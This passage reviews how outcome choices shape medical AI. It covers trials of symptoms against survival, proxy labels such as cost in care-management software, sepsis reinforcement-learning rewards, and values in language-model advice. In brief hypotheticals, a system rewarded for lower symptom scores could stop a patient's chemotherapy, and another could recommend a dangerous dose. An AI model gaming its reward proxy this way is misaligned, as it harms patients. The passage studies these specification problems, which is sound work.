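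Survival was so similar that a developer wouldn't need to know exactly how many months of life a patient would give up to be free of angina. Any reasonable weight on symptoms would favour the procedure for a patient with frequent angina, unless she was very worried about the early risk. The trial can't settle the question for people with the worst symptoms, because it excluded anyone whose angina remained unacceptable on full medication. *The Role of Revascularization in Chronic Stable Angina* notes that few patients in the trial had limiting angina at the start, so the average gain may understate how much a procedure could help such people.

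### Patients who know which treatment they had

ISCHEMIA was also an open-label trial, so patients knew which treatment they were getting. Patients who know they have a stent may expect less pain, notice less pain or feel more confident about climbing stairs. Scores rose in both groups during the first three months, by about 11 points with the invasive strategy and 7 without it. Comparing the groups accounts for whatever raised scores in both, but can't separate the effect of opening an artery from the effect of knowing it was opened. Patients with more angina gained more, but this doesn't show which effect was responsible, because patients without angina have little room to report an improvement from either.

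A placebo procedure can separate the two effects. In the ORBITA trial, published in 2017, Rasha Al-Lamee and colleagues recruited people with angina and one severely narrowed artery, and spent six weeks adjusting their medicines. In the catheter laboratory, they gave 200 of these patients headphones and sedation, then randomly chose who would get a stent. The others had the same examination without a stent. Neither the patients nor the staff who looked after them later knew who had received one.

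Six weeks later, patients with stents could exercise for 28 seconds longer than before, and those without could exercise for 12 seconds longer. The 17-second difference had a 95% confidence interval from −9 to 42, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported angina on the Seattle questionnaire. Many cardiologists had expected a much larger effect. Still, the interval included the 30-second gain that the investigators had designed the trial to detect, and a later analysis found that more patients with stents were completely free of angina.

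ORBITA-2 (2023) tested stents in 301 patients who had stopped taking their angina medicines. For 12 weeks, the patients reported their symptoms every day on a smartphone without knowing whether they had a stent. On a scale from 0 to 79, where higher is worse, the average angina score was 2.9 with a stent and 5.6 with the placebo procedure. About 40% of patients with stents had no angina at the end, compared with 15% of those who had the placebo procedure. Stents do relieve angina, but they seem to add less when medicines have already relieved much of it.

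Most hospital records resemble an open-label trial without the randomization. If a developer rewarded a system for lower reported angina in such records, the system would credit the stent with relief that came from the patient's expectations. A patient might value that relief whatever its cause, but stents carry risks, and another treatment the patient believes in might bring the same relief without them. Developers should use blinded trials, where they exist, to estimate how a treatment changes symptoms. Where only open-label trials exist, developers could halve the reported benefit and check whether the system's recommendation changes. These precautions matter less for deaths, because a patient's expectations can't change how investigators count them.

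### Similar survival and different side effects in prostate cancer

A trial can't blind patients to whether they had major surgery, but some of their reports are hard to explain by expectation. The ProtecT trial in Britain enrolled 1,643 men whose prostate cancer had not spread and randomly assigned them to surgery, radiotherapy or active monitoring. In active monitoring, doctors repeat tests and treat the cancer if it seems to be advancing. Jenny Donovan and colleagues reported the men's own accounts in 2016, and Freddie Hamdy and colleagues reported deaths over a median follow-up of 15 years in 2023.

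| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer by 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer had spread by 15 years | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Used pads for leaking urine at 6 months | 4% | 46% | 5% |
| Used pads for leaking urine at 6 years | 8% | 17% | 4% |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse at 6 months | 52% | 12% | 22% |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse at 6 years | 30% | 17% | 27% |

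A man knows whether he is wearing a pad, so belief in his treatment can't plausibly explain the gap between 46% and 4% in pad use. Radiotherapy caused more bowel problems than the other options. Many of the men in the monitoring group eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, which probably reduced the later differences.

Measuring the outcomes more precisely would not remove this trade-off. One man may accept a risk of incontinence to halve the chance that his cancer spreads, while another with the same test results may prefer to keep his sex life for now and have treatment later if he needs it. A system that minimized the spread of cancer would advise both men against monitoring. A system that minimized deaths from prostate cancer would choose surgery because of a difference of less than 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

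Adding a general quality-of-life score to the objective would not help either man much. Donovan and colleagues found that the groups did not differ significantly in general quality of life, anxiety or depression. Most men may have adapted, or the general questions may have been too broad to detect a problem that affects one part of life. Either way, a system using only the general score would treat the three options as nearly equal, although many of the men would care a great deal which one they got.

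When outcomes conflict in this way, developers should train a system on more than one endpoint. They can train it to predict each outcome separately, then combine the predictions according to how much each outcome matters to the patient. PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing antidepressants, takes this approach to side effects.

### Slower tumour growth without longer life

In ProtecT, the spread of cancer mattered to the men in its own right, but progression on a scan can be a much weaker guide to anything a patient would notice. The GLARIUS trial tested this in 170 people with glioblastoma, a fast-growing brain cancer. All had radiotherapy, and Ulrich Herrlinger and colleagues compared a combination that included bevacizumab, which blocks blood vessel growth, with the standard chemotherapy.

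After six months, 79% of patients on the bevacizumab combination were alive without progression, compared with 43% on the standard treatment. The median time to progression or death was 9.7 months versus 6.0. But median overall survival was 16.6 months with the combination and 17.5 with the standard treatment, and patients' quality of life didn't differ between the groups over the course of the disease. A developer who used progression-free survival as the reward would still call the combination a large success.

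There are two plausible explanations. One is that bevacizumab makes blood vessels leak less of the dye that shows up on a brain scan, so a tumour can look better without being much smaller. If so, progression was a poor surrogate. The other is that most patients in the standard group who had further treatment after progression received bevacizumab at that point, so the trial largely compared survival with early and late use of the drug. Similar survival would then not show that the drug does nothing. A system trained on survival in such a trial would usefully learn that the timing makes little difference, but it could also wrongly treat the drug as unnecessary.

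Two larger trials of bevacizumab for glioblastoma, AVAglio (921 patients) and RTOG 0825 (637 patients), used a placebo and were published in 2014. In both, median progression-free survival was several months longer with bevacizumab (10.6 against 6.2 months in AVAglio, and 10.7 against 7.3 in RTOG 0825), while overall survival was almost the same. AVAglio reported that patients kept their quality of life for longer on bevacizumab, whereas RTOG 0825 reported more symptoms, worse quality of life and more decline in thinking and memory.

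The definition of deterioration may be part of the explanation. AVAglio's main quality-of-life analysis counted patients as having deteriorated when their score dropped, their tumour progressed or they died. A drug that delayed progression could therefore do well on this measure even if no patient felt any better. A developer who used "time to deterioration" as a patient-centred objective would unknowingly be optimizing partly for scan results.

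Patients can also feel better on a drug that doesn't lengthen their lives. *Gemcitabine plus best supportive care (BSC) vs BSC*, a lung cancer trial published in 2000, used quality of life as its primary outcome. Among 300 patients who already had symptoms, 22% of those given the chemotherapy drug gemcitabine had a marked and lasting improvement in their symptoms, compared with 9% of those given supportive care alone. Median survival was 5.7 months with the drug and 5.9 without. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, so expectation may account for some of the difference in symptoms. Still, a system trained on survival alone would rate the drug no better than supportive care.

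Researchers can test whether progression is a good surrogate for survival by calculating, across many trials of similar treatments, how closely the treatments' effects on progression correlate with their effects on survival. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, stress that researchers must do this for each disease and each type of treatment. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites the thresholds of IQWiG, a German agency that evaluates treatments. The agency considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70.

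A developer could apply the same test before using a surrogate as a training target. A surrogate may pass for one class of drug and fail for another, so a system that recommends new drugs would need new evidence for each class. Regulatory approval does not replace this test. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* examined 28 trials behind US approvals that used a surrogate as the primary endpoint. Overall survival improved significantly in seven, and quality of life improved in five. Quality of life improved in 12 of the 39 trials that used survival as a primary endpoint.

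### Answers that never reach the record

Patient reports and tumour measurements sometimes seem to disagree because the patients who could have shown a difference have stopped answering questionnaires. *Association of progression-free survival with patient-reported outcomes and survival* describes a trial that compared panitumumab, a drug for advanced colorectal cancer, with supportive care alone. The quality-of-life analysis included 207 patients on the drug and 184 on supportive care. The table shows how many completed the EQ-5D health questionnaire.

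| Week | Panitumumab | Supportive care alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 189 | 129 |
| 8 | 111 | 47 |
| 12 | 91 | 14 |
| 16 | 62 | 7 |

Patients were due to fill in the questionnaire during treatment and at a visit 30 days afterwards. Those whose cancer progressed quickly would mostly have left treatment early, and more of them were in the supportive care group. The seven people in that group (4%) who still answered at week 16 were probably doing unusually well. A system trained on the week-16 scores would compare them with 62 patients on the drug, and could easily underestimate how much the drug helped.

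Whole trials can be missing as well. Servetto and colleagues started with 158 lung cancer trials. Forty had no plan to measure quality of life, and in another 37 the investigators planned to measure it but never published the results. Scott (2026) reported on a review of prostate, kidney and bladder cancer trials with the same problem. Investigators were more likely to publish quality-of-life results if the trial had succeeded on its main endpoint. In published trials, patient reports and traditional endpoints may therefore appear to agree more often than they do.

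The wording of medical papers is a further source of bias for AI systems that learn from them. Samuel and colleagues found that in 16 of the 34 trials where quality of life did not improve, the publication described the result positively, for example by saying that the drug "maintained" quality of life. Such descriptions were more common in industry-funded studies. Servetto and colleagues found favourable descriptions in 11 of 37 company-sponsored trials without an improvement, and in none of 14 others. A language model that learned from these papers might repeat the favourable descriptions as findings.

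A developer can reduce these problems by using the scores instead of the published conclusions, and by following patients after they stop treatment, but neither step recovers missing answers. If the missing answers could plausibly reverse a comparison, the system should treat the effect on quality of life as unknown, because treating it as zero would favour whichever outcome the investigators recorded more completely.

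### Too few patients to tell

Some disagreements arise only because a trial can measure one outcome more precisely than the other. Suppose a drug improves both quality of life and survival. If quality-of-life scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual formula gives a trial with about 63 patients in each group an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. If the drug also lowers the death rate by 20%, investigators need about 630 deaths for the same chance of detecting the reduction. A trial with 300 patients would probably show that people feel better but fail to show that they live longer.

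Many trials would then report "no significant difference" in survival, and a developer might record that as no effect. Suppose a trial had 200 deaths and an estimated 15% reduction in the death rate, with a 95% confidence interval from a 36% reduction to a 12% increase. A system should use the whole range, because the drug may well lengthen life even though the trial can't confirm it.

Even the larger trials leave some uncertainty about deaths. ISCHEMIA's confidence interval for death over the first 3.2 years ran from a 17% reduction with the invasive strategy to a 32% increase. ProtecT had only 45 deaths from prostate cancer. A rough calculation from its results suggests that, compared with monitoring, surgery could prevent nearly 3 of these deaths per 100 men or cause about 1. A difference of 3 in 100 might be enough to sway an undecided man. Combining trials narrows such ranges if the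 patients and treatments are similar enough.

### Why people who feel better tend to live longer

Across patients, survival and patient reports are closely related, even though treatments often affect them differently. In 2025, Huang and colleagues combined data from 69 cancer trials, covering 44,030 patients, and found that patients' reports at the start of a trial predicted how long they would live. *Association of change in health-related quality of life and treatment discontinuation*, an analysis of two breast cancer trials, found that worsening scores on 13 of 15 scales were also linked to a higher risk of death. The exceptions were constipation and diarrhoea.

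The most likely reason is that a more advanced cancer both makes people feel worse and shortens their lives. A patient may notice weakness or loss of appetite before a scan shows anything new. Her answers are therefore a valuable input to a system that predicts survival.

A treatment can improve patients' answers without lengthening their lives, even when patients who report feeling better tend to live longer. Suppose patients with mild disease score 70 for quality of life and live 24 months, while patients with severe disease score 50 and live 12 months. Each extra point is then associated with 0.6 more months of life. If a painkiller raised every patient's score by 10 points and left survival unchanged, a system that relied on this correlation would predict 6 more months. If a harsh chemotherapy lowered every score by 10 points and added 3 months, the same system would predict a loss of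 6. Within each treatment group, the patients who felt better would still live longer, because neither drug changes who has the milder disease.

The CO.20 trial tested adding brivanib to the standard drug cetuximab in patients with colorectal cancer. *Clustering on longitudinal quality‐of‐life measurements using growth mixture models for clinical prognosis* sorted the patients into three classes by how their global quality of life changed over the first 16 weeks. In both treatment groups, the class with the best scores lived longest. Adding brivanib delayed progression by about a month and a half but did not significantly lengthen life (median survival was 8.8 months with it and 8.1 without). It also caused more severe side effects and an earlier decline in quality of life. The link between quality of life and survival within each group would not have helped anyone predict these effects.

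Relying on such a correlation was also the mistake behind the heart drugs in CAST. To use patient reports as a substitute for survival, or the reverse, a developer would need evidence that treatments that change one also reliably change the other. The reviews by Samuel, Servetto and their colleagues suggest that the link between treatment effects on the two is too weak to justify either substitution.

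### Acting on what patients report

Patient reports may still help people live longer if someone responds to them. Ethan Basch and colleagues tested this with 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer at one New York hospital. They randomly assigned some to report 12 common symptoms through a computer system, which alerted a nurse when a symptom was severe or getting worse. The others told their doctors about symptoms at appointments, as usual.

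After six months, quality of life had improved for 34% of patients in the reporting group and 18% of the others. In 2017 the team reported that median survival was also longer in the reporting group, at 31.2 months compared with 26.0. Nurses could deal with problems earlier, and patients in the reporting group stayed on chemotherapy longer, which may explain part of the gain. A 2024 meta-analysis of 45 trials of patient-reported measures in cancer care estimated that using them lowered the risk of death by about 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%).

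A larger trial has since weakened the evidence that symptom reporting lengthens survival, though it supported the benefit to how patients felt. In PRO-TECT, Basch and colleagues randomly assigned 52 community cancer practices, with 1,191 patients, to use weekly symptom reports or continue usual care. Patients in the practices that used the reports had better physical function, symptom control and quality of life. The final results, published in 2025, showed no difference in overall survival. The first trial's survival result may have been partly luck, or staff at the single specialist hospital where it took place may have responded to the alerts more effectively.

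In all of these trials, clinicians received the reports and decided how to respond. An AI system rewarded for lowering symptom scores could be rewarded for stopping a patient's chemotherapy, which is often the quickest way to reduce her nausea but could shorten her life. A nurse who sees the same report can offer an anti-sickness drug first and ask the patient whether she wants to continue chemotherapy.

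## Studies of clinical algorithms and the outcomes they were given

Unlike a nurse, an algorithm that ranks patients or recommends doses can't act on concerns left out of its objective, so the outcome its developers choose matters a great deal. Researchers have examined this choice in software that picks patients for extra care, a model that reads knee X-rays, and a system for treating sepsis.

### Medical cost as a stand-in for need

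Many US hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to people with complicated illnesses. The help is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, software of this kind scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

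"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019) compared the algorithm's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital with the patients' medical records. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for extra help, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

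The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Costs measure the care people receive, and equally sick people can receive different amounts. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two people have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000, while the other struggles to get time off work for appointments and costs $10,200. Software that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second person lower, so making it more accurate would not fix the ranking. Obermeyer and colleagues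 suggest several reasons for the gap in spending, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

They then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
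| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group, even though each model was reasonably good at finding patients who would do badly on the other two measures.

In the study's best-known estimate, Obermeyer and colleagues found that without the bias, the Black share of the patients whom the hospital automatically identified would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cut-off from each group were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

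Doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the company and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%. In October 2019, New York regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, the manufacturer's parent company, either to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

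The new labels also leave things out. A count of chronic conditions gives mild asthma the same weight as disabling arthritis, and it includes only conditions that a doctor has recorded. People who rarely see a doctor may therefore still look healthier than they are. None of the labels included how patients felt.

### Reported pain in place of a radiologist's grade

In 2021 Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues tried a label that came from patients. They studied knee osteoarthritis, which radiologists usually grade from an X-ray on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause might be outside the knee, such as stress, or it might be damage in the knee that the grade misses. Surgery could help only if the cause is damage.

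The team trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain the patient had reported in that knee, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The table shows how much of this gap, and of similar gaps by income and education, each measure of the X-ray could explain.

| Gap in reported pain | Explained by the radiologist's grade | Explained by the network's score |
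|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The 43% figure (95% confidence interval, 33% to 56%) suggests that a good part of the extra pain has a physical cause that the standard grade misses.

Pierson's team found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of the same race, which it could not have done by detecting race alone. This matters because groups may use pain scales differently, as national groups seem to do with the QLQ-C30, and a network that could tell a patient's race from the image might simply have learned which patients give higher ratings. Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays.

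A 2024 study gives reason for some caution. Brandon Hill and colleagues used knee X-rays from the same research project to train networks that predicted, better than chance, whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans. Knee X-rays presumably don't show either habit, so the networks must have picked up on other clues, such as differences between clinics. Pierson's team had checked for this problem and found no evidence that their network relied on a particular clinic, but they said their result needed testing in other populations.

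The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so a hospital still needs to ask patients how much pain they are in. The score is more useful as evidence of damage, which matters because patients with worse grades are more likely to get surgery. If surgeons considered people with severe pain and a severe network score, rather than a severe grade, the proportion of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not test whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain.

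### Ninety-day survival in sepsis

Doctors treat the dangerously low blood pressure of sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, explains that doctors traditionally gave fluids first and added vasopressors if the pressure stayed too low, but that they still disagree about the right balance between the two.

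Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician, a system for choosing sepsis treatments, and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It learned from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US hospital. The system sorted patients into 750 states using 48 measurements, and every four hours it chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and an equal penalty if not.

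In those records, 18.9% of patients had died by 90 days. The algorithm received the same reward for every other patient, whether they had gone back to work or were still on a ventilator. Many survivors of sepsis do not recover fully. In 2010 Theodore Iwashyna and colleagues reported that the share of patients with moderate to severe cognitive impairment rose from 6.1% before severe sepsis to 16.7% afterwards. The reward also did not account for how long patients spent on machines, whether they had wanted such treatment, or deaths after day 90.

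Critics argued that the AI Clinician should be rewarded for better blood pressure. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that treatments can improve blood pressure or urine output and still make long-term survival worse. They had chosen 90-day survival "as this is what matters to patients". This choice avoids the mistake that CAST exposed, and nearly all patients do want to survive, but it assumes that nothing else should affect the choice of dose. The database for the final test did not record deaths at 90 days, so the developers had to count deaths in hospital instead.

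Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of their system's choices at 84.5 and the doctors' choices at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100. The method relies on the parts of the records where doctors happened to do what the system would have done. Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the study, used the same kind of estimate on a smaller set of patients and found that giving no drugs usually appeared better than the doctors' choices. Komorowski and colleagues answered that a no-drug policy matches only the records of the healthiest patients, whereas their system recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. That is a fair defence of the system, but it also shows that a high estimated reward can be misleading.

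Medical Xpress (2018) reported that the team planned to trial the system in UK hospitals. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) tested an interface built on the same model with 24 intensive care clinicians, who often followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or delaying another. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) judged physicians' choices by how highly experts rated each treatment, rather than by outcomes that patients reported.

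As with the cost software, the omissions came from the outcome the developers chose, so a better model would not have fixed them. The cost software did harm without anything like the full optimization in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes, because its label ranked the wrong people first from the start.

### Weights, time limits and forbidden actions

Developers of more recent systems still often reward survival alone. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, for example, describes a system for giving steroids in sepsis whose only goal was to minimize deaths. Other developers use composite rewards, which are weighted sums of several outcomes. In a review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns that the weights contain judgements about which outcomes matter and how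 soon. A convenient addition, such as a reward for shorter hospital stays, may also lead a system to send patients home too early.

Small changes in the weights given to outcomes can change what a system recommends. Suppose treatment 1 gives a patient an 80% chance of survival and three days off machines in the first week, and treatment 2 gives her a 78% chance and five days. If each percentage point of survival counts for 1 point and each day off machines counts for 0.9, treatment 1 scores higher, at 82.7 to 82.5. If each day counts for 1.1, treatment 2 scores higher, at 83.5 to 83.3. The scores hardly change, but the switch might matter a great deal to a patient who cares mainly about survival or mainly about getting off machines.

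Zhao recommends that researchers vary the weights as a main part of their analysis. If small changes to the weights lead to very different policies, the study "has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". When people disagree about a trade-off, Zhao would rather see the range of possible compromises than a single weighted score.

Developers also have to choose when to stop counting deaths. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) used survival rewards for comparison that counted deaths only up to discharge from intensive care. They argued that a system penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn that stabilizing and discharging the patient had been a mistake. This is a reasonable concern about training, but the cutoff means that a patient who dies on an ordinary ward a week after leaving intensive care counts as a success. Komorowski's team chose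 90 days because they cared about longer-term survival. Neither team's argument relies on evidence about what patients would choose.

Xu and colleagues also warn that a system may keep patients alive through excessive treatment. Their method uses a language model to write the reward, which favours stable measurements and subtracts a penalty for more intensive treatment. The penalty depends on the size of the intervention, not on how patients experience it, so a large dose that a patient barely notices could be penalised more than a small one that makes her miserable.

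Some actions should be impossible however large their apparent benefit. Zhao argues that a large penalty is not enough, because other rewards can outweigh it. Suppose survival earns 100 points, death loses 100 and a dangerous dose loses 50. If incomplete records lead the system to estimate that the dose raises the chance of survival from 60% to 90%, it will recommend the dose, because the expected gain of 60 points exceeds the penalty. Removing the dose from the system's options prevents this.

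The AI Clinician's developers have used both approaches. The original system could choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often in the same state. In 2022 Paul Festor, Komorowski and colleagues defined four kinds of hazardous decision and changed the reward to discourage them, which made the retrained system safer when tested on past records. Removing options protects patients only if doctors have listed the right dangers, and it can also rule out a treatment that an unusual patient needs. It works best for actions that are wrong for practically everyone, so it helps little with preference-sensitive decisions.

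### Rewards learned from discharge summaries

Developers can try to learn a reward from judgements that clinicians have already written down, instead of choosing weights by hand. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, used the summaries that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 were for deaths, 3 for survival with a poor outcome, 4 for partial recovery and 5 for a good recovery.

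The team then trained a reward model on pairs of patients, using the same kind of formula that chatbot developers use for pairs of answers. The model gives each four-hour step a reward, and a patient's total is the sum of these. Training adjusts the step rewards so that patients with better scores get higher totals. The trained model needs only measurements and doses, so it can rate a treatment before anyone has written a summary.

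Tan and colleagues trained several sepsis treatment policies on about 25,000 intensive care stays, changing only the reward, much as Obermeyer's experiment varied the labels. The policy whose reward was based on summaries was about as closely linked to survival as the one rewarded for survival alone. Patients whose doctors had treated them more as the summary-based policy recommended also came out of shock sooner, spent more days without organ support and received lower doses, and these links were stronger than for the other policies. The pattern was similar in a Dutch database.

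These results are promising, but they don't show that the policy would help patients. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so a policy that favours low doses can look good because it matches the treatment of healthier people. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but acknowledge that this may not remove the problem. The total reward also correlated more strongly than the survival reward with a score for where patients went after hospital (0.59 versus 0.41), but some of that agreement was expected because the language model had been instructed to consider where they went.

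The summaries distinguish between survivors, which 90-day survival could not do. It is less clear that they contain patients' values, because doctors write them mainly for other clinicians and include a patient's wishes only if they think them worth recording. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries with the same five categories and agreed with the language model almost as closely as with each other. The model therefore scores summaries much as clinicians do when they follow the same instructions, but no patients took part in the check.

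The instructions contain strong judgements about outcomes. A move to hospice or comfort care "strongly favors" a score of 3, the lowest for anyone who survives. Suppose the woman who preferred treatment B developed sepsis, recovered enough to leave hospital and went home with hospice care, as she had wanted. She might consider that a good result, but the model would probably score it as a poor one. The instructions also rank every survivor above everyone who died, although some people consider certain states of health worse than death.

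### Rewards learned from clinicians' overrides

Doctors also express a judgement whenever they reject a computer's advice. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning from these overrides. Singh and colleagues work at Altitude, a company that runs a system for advising clinicians on chronic diseases. They cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. They treat each override as a comparison in which a clinician preferred one action to another, whereas hospitals usually treat it as a failure of the alert or the doctor.

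Doctors override software for several reasons, and only some of them mean the advice was bad. Suppose the software recommends a heart failure drug. One doctor refuses because the patient's potassium is too high, which is a good reason to change the recommendation. Another refers the patient to a specialist because he has never prescribed the drug and doesn't trust himself to. If 35 out of 50 doctors made that referral for the same reason, a simple system would count their overrides against the drug and stop recommending it.

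To avoid this, the framework gives more weight to clinicians with more skill in the area. It uses the reward-model formula from chatbot training, but first multiplies the difference in reward between the alternative and the recommendation by a number, β, that increases with the clinician's skill. If the alternative is better by 1 point, an expert with a β of 2 should choose it about 88% of the time and a beginner with a β of 0.5 about 62% of the time, so the beginner's choice is weaker evidence. But the system has to estimate skill from the same kind of data, so it could mistake a good doctor with unusual patients for an unskilled one. Singh and colleagues say tests of the framework's predictions are under way.

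They acknowledge that overrides reflect more than medical judgement. A doctor whose clinic is paid per visit has a financial reason to refer patients, while a clinic paid for results has a reason to start the drug. The reward in their framework therefore depends on the payment contract, and the best action for the same patient can differ between contracts. They argue that paying for outcomes is necessary for learning a reward that serves patients. This may well be better than paying for visits, but a contract can pay only for measured outcomes, such as hospital admissions, and as with the cost software, the measure may suit the payer better than the patient.

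Patients have little place in the framework. It sorts overrides into five types by cause: missing information, clinical disagreement, lack of time, local rules and lack of skill. A refusal by a patient who understood the advice would probably count as missing information, although it might be the most important fact about the decision. Recording refusals separately, with the patient's reason, would be a fairly easy improvement.

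Zhao asks researchers to list every part of a reward and the people who helped choose it. For the summaries, those people would be the researchers who wrote the scoring instructions and the doctors who wrote the notes. For the overrides, they would include clinicians and whoever negotiated the payment contract. Both methods could still supply useful medical knowledge, such as which patients can safely do without a drug.

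### Patient reports in trials of medical AI

An algorithm with a narrow objective might still be good for patients, and a trial could find out by asking them. Pearce and colleagues searched the main public registry for trials registered up to September 2022. Of the 627 AI trials they found, 152 (24%) planned to use at least one measure that patients fill in. They found that AI trials used such measures less than other trials did.

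That figure is based on a broad definition that includes simple rating lines and questionnaires about patients' experience of care or how easy a device was to use, so it is not comparable with the figures from Kuharic and colleagues, who counted only established health questionnaires. Patient-reported measures were most common in trials of AI for muscle, bone and joint problems, followed by mental health, where symptoms are often the reason for treatment. AI trials without them most often concerned the digestive system. The proportion of AI trials using these measures rose over time.

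A 2024 review by Ryan Han and colleagues covered 86 completed randomized trials of AI in clinical practice, and 70 of them (81%) had a positive result on their main outcome. Most of the trials' main outcomes measured how well doctors detected or diagnosed disease. An AI system that helps a doctor find more polyps during a colonoscopy may well prevent some cancers, but a count of polyps doesn't show whether patients live longer or feel better, or how many had a harmless growth removed.

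In 2023, Samantha Cruz Rivera and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the registry study, discussed the reasons for the gap. Hospitals collect patient reports in fragmented ways, often without suitable computer systems, and may choose questionnaires that don't suit the patients. Some clinicians see little value in the answers. Developers also tend to test AI against clinicians' performance instead of patient outcomes, so they can finish a system without needing patient reports.

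Cruz Rivera and colleagues also point to a shortage of large datasets that contain patient reports. Insurers had recorded costs for millions of people before anyone trained software to predict costs, and intensive care units had recorded doses and deaths. Pierson's team could train a network on pain only because a study funded by the US National Institutes of Health had already asked thousands of people how much their knees hurt.

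## Experiments on the values language models bring to medical advice

Language models learn mostly from text, so their developers don't have to pick a label such as cost or survival, or decide how many months of life a patient should give up to avoid nausea. A chatbot will still usually recommend one treatment over another if a patient asks, and any recommendation weighs some effects more heavily than others. Researchers have begun to measure these default weights and test whether they change when a patient says what she wants.

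*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes two boys whose doctors could prescribe growth hormone. The first is 8, shorter than 97% of boys his age, and has a mutation that stops him from making enough of the hormone. Treating him is uncontroversial. The second is 14 and has always been shorter than about 90% of boys his age. His doctors have found no cause for his height. His hormone level peaks at 8 in a test, which is below the normal range in the United States (above 10) but within it in many other countries (above 7). Two years of daily injections carry a risk of rare side effects and might add little or no height. His doctor might think the treatment isn't worth it, while the boy might think it is for even a chance of 2 cm.

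Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the older boy's case and told it to answer as his doctor, as his insurance company and as his parents. It weighed the risks and benefits differently each time. Someone who doesn't specify a point of view gets the model's default, and may not realize that the model could have answered from a different one.

### Where the default comes from

What a language model learns about growth hormone from its training text depends on who has written about it, and drug companies, medical societies and worried parents don't write equal amounts. It also depends on which texts developers choose to include.

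The example answers and ratings that developers add afterwards can come from very few people. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If raters tend to prefer answers that recommend caution, the reward model will give cautious answers higher scores, including answers about growth hormone that no rater saw. The language model can then end up recommending caution for short teenagers without anyone having decided that it should.

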